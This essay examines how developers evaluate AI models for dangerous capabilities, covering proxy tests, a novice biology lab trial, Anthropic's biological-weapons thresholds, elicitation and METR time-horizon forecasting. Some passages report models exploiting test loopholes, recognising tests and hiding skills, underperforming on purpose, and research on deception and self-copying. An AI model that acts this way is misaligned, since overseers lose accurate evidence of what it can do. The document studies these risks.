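| Threat scenario | A few people with no criminal experience steal a painting from a museum and sell it. |
| Component tasks | They must choose a time, get past the alarm, carry the painting away and find a buyer. |
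| Proxy tests | The developer cannot stage a theft, so it writes exam questions about each component. |
| Threshold | The developer decides to treat a score of 80% on every component as dangerous. |
| Decision | Below the threshold, the developer releases the model as usual. Above it, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. |

Using the exam questions to predict whether a model could help with the theft assumes that skill is systematic. A developer that clears a model because it fails the questions assumes it would also fail to help real thieves, and a developer that restricts a model because it passes assumes it could help them. If competence is unsystematic, neither conclusion is reliable.

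Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous by finding just one way it could help thieves succeed. Declaring it safe is harder to justify, because that requires good reason to think there is no such way.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed how 12 AI companies set out this kind of reasoning in their published safety policies. Under its standard, a company should state how much risk it will accept, choose measurable indicators of that risk, and commit to specific protections once an indicator reaches a given level. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a threshold is in the right place.

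### A false alarm and a miss

Suppose the model answers 95% of the questions on each component correctly. It correctly identifies Monday night as the museum's quietest time, how the alarm works, a train as less conspicuous than a van, and the kind of collector who might buy the painting. If the components were independent, the model would get all four right 81% of the time. But when someone asks for a complete plan, the model has the thieves leave by train on a Monday night, when no trains run, with a painting too large to fit through the carriage door. Each choice limits the others, and because the separate questions didn't test for that, the developer has restricted a model that could not have helped with the theft.

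Now suppose a different model fails every question about alarms. The developer reasons that nobody can steal the painting without getting past the alarm, and releases the model. A user asks it to write a letter from an invented foreign museum, requesting the painting for an exhibition. The letter is so convincing that the staff pack the painting themselves. The developer had no questions about letters because its list of components assumed a break-in. More questions about alarms would not have revealed the problem.

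The more routes there are, the less reassuring it is that the model fails on a few of them, because thieves need only one that works. If all the routes depended on the same skill, though, failing the tested ones would be strong evidence that the model would fail the rest.

Missing a dangerous capability is usually worse for safety than raising a false alarm. A false alarm deprives people of useful help until the developer corrects it, whereas a miss can cause irreversible harm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above about 0.1%.

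Whether failing the tests can lower the chance of danger that far depends on how systematic the model's skill is. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and a harmless model would always fail the tests. If a dangerous model would fail them only 0.5% of the time, failure lowers the chance of danger to about 0.06%, and the developer can release the model. If a dangerous model would fail them 20% of the time, because the chosen items often miss what it can do, failure lowers the chance only to 2.2%, which is more than 20 times the most the developer can accept.

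Testers can look for routes missing from the list by probing the model without a list. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made a related commitment, to search for kinds of risk they had not yet identified, and most companies scored near zero. These scores measure written commitments, so some companies may have been doing more in practice.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether high scores in written biology tests carry over to a laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through five tasks that together modeled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models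 of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some biology questions.

Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. AI may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). Participants with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

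These results are much less impressive than the models' scores on written tests. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their performance on such tests, on which leading models already outperformed experts. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks.

Some of the gap is due to how people used the models. Novices may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows a technique better than text does. But the models also made mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A model that answers exam questions about laboratory work well may still give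 bad advice on a particular experiment.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect 64% of the time. The researchers had expected much higher success rates in both groups, which would have made a difference easier to detect.

The trial also did not test the whole process. Participants completed the steps separately and did not have to combine them, obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Someone who succeeded at every step might therefore still have failed at the whole project.

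The trial is weak evidence that today's models are safe, because models have improved greatly since mid-2025 and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since better tools or more skilled users could get more out of a model. The trial does establish that a high score on a written test can greatly overstate how much a model helps beginners, and it provides a baseline for later trials.

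Developers are trying to make written tests more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the polished images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. These tasks are a closer proxy for the real work, but they still do not show whether a beginner could carry out the experiment.

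### Anthropic's judgments about biological weapons

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing how the company tested the model and what it concluded about risk. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

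Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports high scores on most of the written tests for CB-1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Small differences on that test mean little, because an update to the testing software reversed the ranking of two earlier models.

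Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, well short of the level at which Anthropic would become concerned. But Anthropic doubts that the test is a meaningful proxy. The automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not, so the score could be too low or too high. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future system cards.

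Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had and applied the corresponding safeguards. Under this policy, Anthropic does not need to know exactly how well the test scores predict how much the model would help in practice.

The decision on CB-2 relies more on extrapolation, because Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold. It based this conclusion mainly on weaknesses that human experts observed, including a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. An argument from weaknesses can be stronger than one from low scores on a few items. If every route to a new weapon requires good judgment, and the model has poor judgment everywhere, no untested route will work. But this again assumes that the weakness is systematic, and the model might have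 good judgment in cases the experts did not try.

The experts' ratings varied widely. Two chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero for usefulness. In another exercise, teams of biologists and people skilled in using AI planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with a plant disease specialist, and the best team without one outscored a specialist team on every measure. This suggests the model could make up for some missing expertise, at least in written plans, but the specialists noticed problems the model had missed.

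*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably did not cross CB-2. It criticizes Anthropic for relying on so few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and for not reporting any outside assessment of the biological risk. It also says that one automated test may have given the model too few resources to show its full ability.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Mythos 5.2's research exercises. In one, on viruses that infect bacteria, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would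 take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what results would have changed it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in what they can do. He is not convinced that Anthropic's method would predict it.

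A simple calculation shows how such a jump could happen. Suppose a project has five independent parts and fails if any of them fails. A model that succeeds at four of the parts 95% of the time and at the fifth 5% of the time will complete the project 4% of the time. If its success rate on the fifth part rises to 80%, it will complete the project 65% of the time. The average score on the five parts rises only from 77% to 92%, so a developer that tracked only this average would miss the sixteenfold increase in the chance of completing the project.

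Even without a new model, a user with the missing skill or a new tool could do the fifth part. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors. A developer can partly guard against the risk from such outside help by separately testing the part the model does worst and asking who or what could make up for the weakness. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, similarly proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on how far a model removes such bottlenecks.

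### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between what tests before release suggest about a model and what happens when people use it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become harder to test models reliably before release and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They also note that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. A model that does this can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

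Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties that might contribute to a different danger, people losing control of an AI system. These properties include strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. The ratings cover three conditions needed to infer risk from test results: that a test measures the intended property, that it covers the property's full range, and that its results carry over to the real world.

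None of the 19 studies rated highly on the third link. Overall, Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. For instance, one study found some evidence that models could copy themselves, and another found some evidence that they could not. The systems in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings do not cover today's models.

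Better research may not fully close this gap. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions. To be certain whether a system could spread across other people's computers and resist removal, they would have to let it try. The lack of realistic evidence is therefore not a sign that the danger is absent.

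Awareness of being tested can separately cause wrong predictions. Even a model with perfectly systematic skills could behave differently when it recognizes a test, for example by hiding a skill or following rules it would otherwise break. More varied questions help reveal patchy skill, but they do not solve this problem if the model recognizes them as tests too. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often do so without saying so, which means evaluators cannot rely on the model's words to detect awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Still, a given low score may reflect a lack of skill rather than awareness of the test.

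### Ways to rely less on extrapolation

Developers do not have to trust proxy tests completely. They can set cautious thresholds, test whole tasks and release a model in stages.

A cautious threshold triggers safeguards before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic has gone further by restricting some biology research on models it judges to be below CB-2.

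Caution can make a model less useful to ordinary users. Claude Fable 5's system sent certain biology questions to a less capable model, including some everyday questions about health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's testing. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system still blocked work with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

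Lowering a threshold also helps only if the test score rises before the dangerous ability appears. In the museum example, the second model failed every question about alarms, so even a threshold of 10% would not have stopped its release. Safeguards that apply regardless of the score would avoid this problem, but they would have to cover letters as well as alarms.

Tests of whole tasks show whether a model can combine its skills, so they would have exposed the first model's useless plan. Success in a realistic test is strong evidence of danger, but failure is much weaker evidence of safety because it may apply only to the route the testers tried. Such tests are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and even that trial tested the steps separately.

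A developer can sometimes observe the real task directly. One danger Anthropic monitors is that AI could greatly speed up AI research, which the company does itself. It therefore checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in its own pace of progress, and looks for signs that models could replace its researchers. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 in September, it found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For a broader picture, METR refers readers to its later assessment, which drew on much more information from inside Anthropic.

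According to Mowshowitz, the estimate in that assessment was that AI sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for this danger. An estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2, but it leaves almost no margin for error. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include such a margin because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Direct observation removes the need for a proxy, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Direct observation also doesn't work for weapons, because the developer cannot wait for them to appear before acting.

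Staged release lets a developer learn from real use before giving everyone full access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Their work may reveal abilities the tests missed. But biologists looking for a cure will not try everything an attacker would, so a long period without incidents among approved users is limited evidence about what attackers could do.

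The risk from the public version also depends on its safeguards, which raise the same problem of extrapolation. A filter that blocks questions about alarms would probably let through a request for a polite letter about a loan. After the first such theft, the developer can tighten the filter or withdraw the model if the model runs only on its own computers, but it can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded.

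## Elicitation: telling an absent skill from an untriggered one

A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or it may need a different prompt, better tools or more tries to show it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best it could do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

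### What it means to have a capability

One success is not enough to show that a model can do a task, since a program that picks words at random will occasionally produce a correct answer. We could instead require reliable success under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and set of tools. That standard doesn't count failures caused by a bad prompt against the model, but it is too generous, because the prompt can supply the answer. If a prompt tells the model to reply "190" to whatever comes next, and the kiwi problem comes next, the model will be right every time without adding anything up.

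Philosophers have long analyzed human abilities by saying that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Some have adapted this to AI, saying that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Here, a model is trying if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, and this does not require intentions. An evaluator can check for this by changing the problem. The answer should change if the numbers do, and stay the same if only the wording does. The model that replies "190" fails this check, because it would give the same reply if Oliver picked 31 kiwis on Friday.

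The conditional analysis explains how a model can refuse to answer a question and still be able to answer it. Training a model to refuse mostly makes it try less often, and may not change how often it succeeds when it does try.

When a model's skill is specific to individual items, "reliably" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model succeeds every time on one item, on every wording of that item, on every item of the same type, or on every recombination of the same skills. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was reliable on famous riddles but not on altered copies of them.

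The check for whether a model was trying can hide patchy skill. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 math problems however the evaluator words them, but its answers to the other 40 change with the wording. The check would classify the model as not trying on those 40. If the evaluator discards them, the model will seem to have succeeded every time it tried. Evaluators who use this check should therefore report how many answers they discarded.

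### Prompts and repeated tries

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to look for an untriggered skill. An evaluator could tell Claude that a riddle may not contain a trick. If Claude then solved most of the altered copies, that would show it had been able to count the days all along. Changes can also make a model perform worse. METR (2024) found that two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than its own very simple one, although all three used the same model.

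Evaluators can also run the same prompt many times. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But repeating a prompt won't help if the model never succeeds with that wording.

Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with one of ten wordings and never with the other nine. Its average chance of success over all ten is 2%. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and runs it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing a success. If the evaluator instead picks a wording at random for each of the 100 runs, the chance is 87%.

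A run of failures also rules out less than it seems to. After 100 failures with one wording, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate with that wording is below 3%. If the true rate is 0.5%, an attacker who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

Repetition can also produce successes that don't reflect skill. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore separates tasks that a model solves reliably from those where an occasional success may be luck. A rare success is useful only if the user can recognize it. A hacker can do this by running 100 programs and keeping the one that works, whereas the museum thieves can't test their plans that way.

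### Longer runs, tools and scaffolds

Letting a model work for longer can matter as much as letting it try again. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in tests by AISI and the security firm Irregular, models released in November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

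In these tests, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens would add about as much as going from 2 million to 4 million. AISI's runs at the highest limit cost about $10 each on average, which is a small amount to spend to reduce the risk of missing a dangerous skill.

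This pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity. When METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's token limit from 8 million to 32 million on a set of mostly software tasks, the result barely changed.

The evidence on scaffolds is also mixed. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds, but they did not. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

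METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. It found no significant difference for either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Switching from one good scaffold to another may therefore reveal little additional skill, although a basic scaffold may still hide a lot of what a model can do.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI's general guidance, says that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that AI progress increasingly comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A test result can therefore become outdated without any change to the model, if someone later finds a better way to use it.

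### Whether training reveals a skill or teaches it

Further training can bring out skills that no prompt does, but it can also create new ones. In METR's 2024 study, the original version of GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of 195 tasks. After OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions and use tools, it succeeded on about 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a way to choose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

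OpenAI's training may have taught GPT-4 new skills, or it may have made GPT-4 use skills it already had. METR spent only a day or two looking for good prompts for the original version and thinks more work would probably have narrowed the gap.

One test is to run the model many times on each item before training it. If it sometimes succeeds, training may only have made it more consistent. Yuan and colleagues' results with string functions suggest that training did more than that, since the original model did not catch up with the trained one even with extra attempts. But the original might have done better with another prompt, so repeated failures do not prove that training created the skill.

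Another way is to train the model on something that could not have taught the skill directly. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on mazes with keys and doors, and the model then starts using switches to open gates. The training can't have taught it what switches do, but it might have taught it to experiment with unfamiliar objects, so this result would not settle the question either.

Some decisions do not depend on whether training revealed a skill or taught it. If anyone can download a model and train it cheaply, the developer should treat a skill that takes 100 examples to teach as nearly as dangerous as one the model already has. If the model runs only on the developer's computers and outsiders cannot train it, counting a newly taught skill would overstate what they could do.

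When a model's competence is unsystematic, training it on one set of combinations may fill the gaps there and leave gaps elsewhere. An evaluator should therefore keep whole combinations out of the training data, not just individual items. Even then, a failure on the held-out combinations could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the training did not elicit it there.

### Whether elicitation carries over to other tasks

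Evaluators usually develop prompts and scaffolds on one set of tasks and use them on another. If the improvement does not carry over, they will underestimate what the model can do on the second set.

The best results come from new tasks of the same kind. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose prompts using 24 research tasks, then tested them on 500 tasks about topics not used in the optimization. The average score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the original 24, as one would expect if some of the chosen prompts had scored well there partly by luck.

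Improvements carry over less reliably between different kinds of task. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) optimized prompts for several tasks in a simple game world. Prompts from complex tasks often helped with others, because they contained general advice about navigation and coordinating several steps. But on one task with a sequence of sub-goals, only prompts developed on that task raised performance above 15%. An evaluator who used only prompts from the other tasks would have underestimated the model's ability on this one.

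Attackers have an advantage here, because they can refine their prompts on the task they actually care about instead of a safer substitute.

Elicitation prompts can also fail to carry over from one model to another, which matters when a developer reuses last year's prompts on a new model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) optimized prompts for eight models and then swapped the prompts between models. One model's prompt improved all seven other models, but the prompt that gave its own model the largest gain made five of the others worse. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), by contrast, prompts developed on one small model helped other models in most cases.

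Scaffolds can also fail for more mundane reasons. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) moved a scaffold to another company's model, and the scaffold then returned nothing on up to 99 of 372 tasks. The scaffold resent all the model's notes at every step, and the new model's notes grew longer than the amount of text it could process at once. These failures are therefore not evidence about what the new model could do.

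### Weak elicitation in published research

Much of the published evidence on what AI cannot do comes from tests with older models or little elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the median paper tested models that scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. This lag is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

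This figure mostly reflects which models the researchers chose, not how well they elicited those models' skills. It also depends on estimated test dates, because most papers do not say when they ran their tests. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The audit's evidence on elicitation is mainly about what papers leave out. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Yet by the audit's estimate, about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Small losses can also add up. If nine separate choices, such as the prompt or the tools, each independently reduced a model's performance by 5%, the model would retain only 63% of its performance.

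Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say how many of the reported failures would disappear with better elicitation. A paper reporting that "AI cannot do X" is weak evidence about the best current models until someone repeats the test on them with reasoning and suitable tools.

### Reading the logs

A log records what the model wrote, which tools it used, what they returned, and how the grader scored the result. It often shows why a run failed, which the score alone cannot do.

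| What the log shows | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a sensible command, but the tool returns an error. | Broken tool | Fix the tool and rerun. |
| The run reaches its limit while the model is still making progress. | Limit too low | Rerun with a higher limit. |
| The model declines to continue. | Refusal | Do not count the run as evidence of missing skill. |
| The answer is right, but the grader rejects its format. | Grading error | Correct the score. |
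| The model uses a wrong method, and nothing gets in its way. | Missing skill, at least on this item | Try close variants. |

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples of all these problems. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Reading the logs can also lower an estimate, since some agents had found the answers to security exercises in online blogs.

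Kirgis and colleagues also examined a benchmark in which agents handle an airline's customer service. They concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made it understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50%. Their measure required an agent to succeed on all five attempts at a task, which magnifies the effect of small faults in a test. If a fault spoils one attempt in ten at random, an agent that otherwise never fails will pass all five only 59% of the time.

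In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) calls failures with an easy fix "spurious" and those without an obvious one "real". The two can be hard to tell apart. In METR's test of Claude Code, Opus 4.5 could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, it used most of its queries on a script that did not print the results. A reminder in the prompt would probably have prevented this, so the failure does not show that the model was unable to solve the task. But a user who did not know to give the reminder would have encountered the same failure.

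Outside evaluators may also need information that is not in the logs. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. A model could also do badly on purpose, although METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Evaluators still have to decide how to count the runs that went wrong. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, and the logs show that 15 of the 40 failures ended at the token limit. Counting those 15 as failures gives a score of 60%, while leaving them out gives 60/85, or 71%. The second figure is probably too high, because runs on harder tasks are more likely to reach the limit. Rerunning the 15 tasks with a higher limit would give a better estimate than either calculation.

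## Forecasting when a dangerous skill will be present

Governments and developers want to know when AI will be able to do something dangerous so that they can prepare safeguards. The usual method is to plot models' scores against release dates and extend the curve. This gives a single date only if models acquire the skill in every context at about the same time.

Suppose forecasters track how often models break into 100 kinds of company network, and expect the average success rate to reach 50% in June 2028. If the skill is systematic, models might then succeed about half the time on every kind. If it is item-specific, they might always succeed on 50 kinds and never on the other 50. The average is the same in both cases, so forecasters cannot tell from the trend in the average which to expect.

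In the item-specific case, models master each kind of network on its own date. If those dates follow a bell curve around June 2028 with a standard deviation of six months, models will probably master the first of the 100 kinds around March 2027, 15 months before the average. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can start then. If the skill were systematic, the same attacker would have a success rate of about 0.6% on every network that month, so they would need many attempts. The difference matters even more to a company trying to predict when its own network will be at risk, because in the item-specific case that date could be a year before or after the average.

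### A task with one weak step

Averages are even less useful for predicting when a model will be able to complete a project with several steps. The table shows three models attempting a ten-step task in which every step must succeed.

| Success rate on each step | Average over steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 89.6% on all ten | 89.6% | 33% |
| 99% on nine, 5% on one | 89.6% | 5% |
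| 99% on nine, 95% on one | 98.6% | 87% |

If a developer replaced the second model with the third, the average would rise by nine points and the chance of completing the task would rise from 5% to 87%. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's tests would catch this kind of jump in advance.

These figures assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. If the first model's failures all occurred on the same attempts, it would complete the task 89.6% of the time instead of 33%. The second model would complete it at most 5% of the time whether or not the steps are independent, because every successful attempt requires the weakest step. This limit no longer applies if the user can check that step and repeat it until it works.

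Researchers have argued about sudden jumps in ability since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, if a model must get ten digits right, raising its accuracy per digit from 80% to 90% to 99% increases its chance of a fully correct answer from 11% to 35% to 90%. A forecaster who tracked accuracy per digit could predict the jump, but the jump would still be real for anyone who needed the whole answer.

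Partial credit, such as the average score over steps, gives less warning when one step lags behind the rest. That average is 89.6% for both of the first two models in the table. A forecaster would have to know which step is weak and track it separately.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve in AI forecasting plots METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, considers METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

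A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To measure it, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks and tested models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h/t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. This describes how hard a task Claude could do, not how long Claude would take to do it.

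Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56. Extending the same curve gives horizons of about 4 minutes at 95%, 30 seconds at 99% and 85 hours at 5%. A 5% success rate might be enough for a hacker who can check the result and try again.

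When a skill counts as "present" therefore depends on how reliable it has to be. If horizons double every 3.6 months and β stays the same, models will reach 50% success on a given task about nine months before they reach 80%, and 5% success about four years before 99%. The four-year estimate is very rough, because few tasks lie so far from the middle of the curve.

### How regular the trend has been

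In November 2026, METR reported that models' time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

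The trend has sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster who had applied the 210-day doubling time to the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have expected a 27-hour horizon around December 2027, about a year too late.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would shift forecast dates by only about four months. The doubling time could also be distorted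 if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

METR (2026) explains that estimates for the best models are especially noisy because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, models would take about 13 months to progress from the low end of that interval to the high end. METR's new tasks are partly meant to address this problem.

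A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AIs. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The result also casts doubt on the estimate that GPT-5 has a 4-minute horizon at a 95% success rate. If 4-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 25-minute ones, GPT-5's success rate on the 4-minute tasks may not be much above 80%.

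### Horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR compared horizons on several benchmarks and found they differed by more than a factor of 100. Many coding and reasoning benchmarks had horizons of an hour or more, while agents that operated a computer through its screen had horizons of only about two minutes, possibly because of poor tools. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a hundredfold difference amounts to two years of progress. A forecaster who used the software curve to predict when a skill would appear in screen-based work could have been wrong by that much, even if horizons in both areas were growing at the same rate.

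Bloom and colleagues rated how messy each task was, for instance whether the situation changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messy tasks than the length of the tasks predicted, but they improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. In METR's latest tests, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

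Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. It warns that progress in other skills may not have accelerated in the same way.

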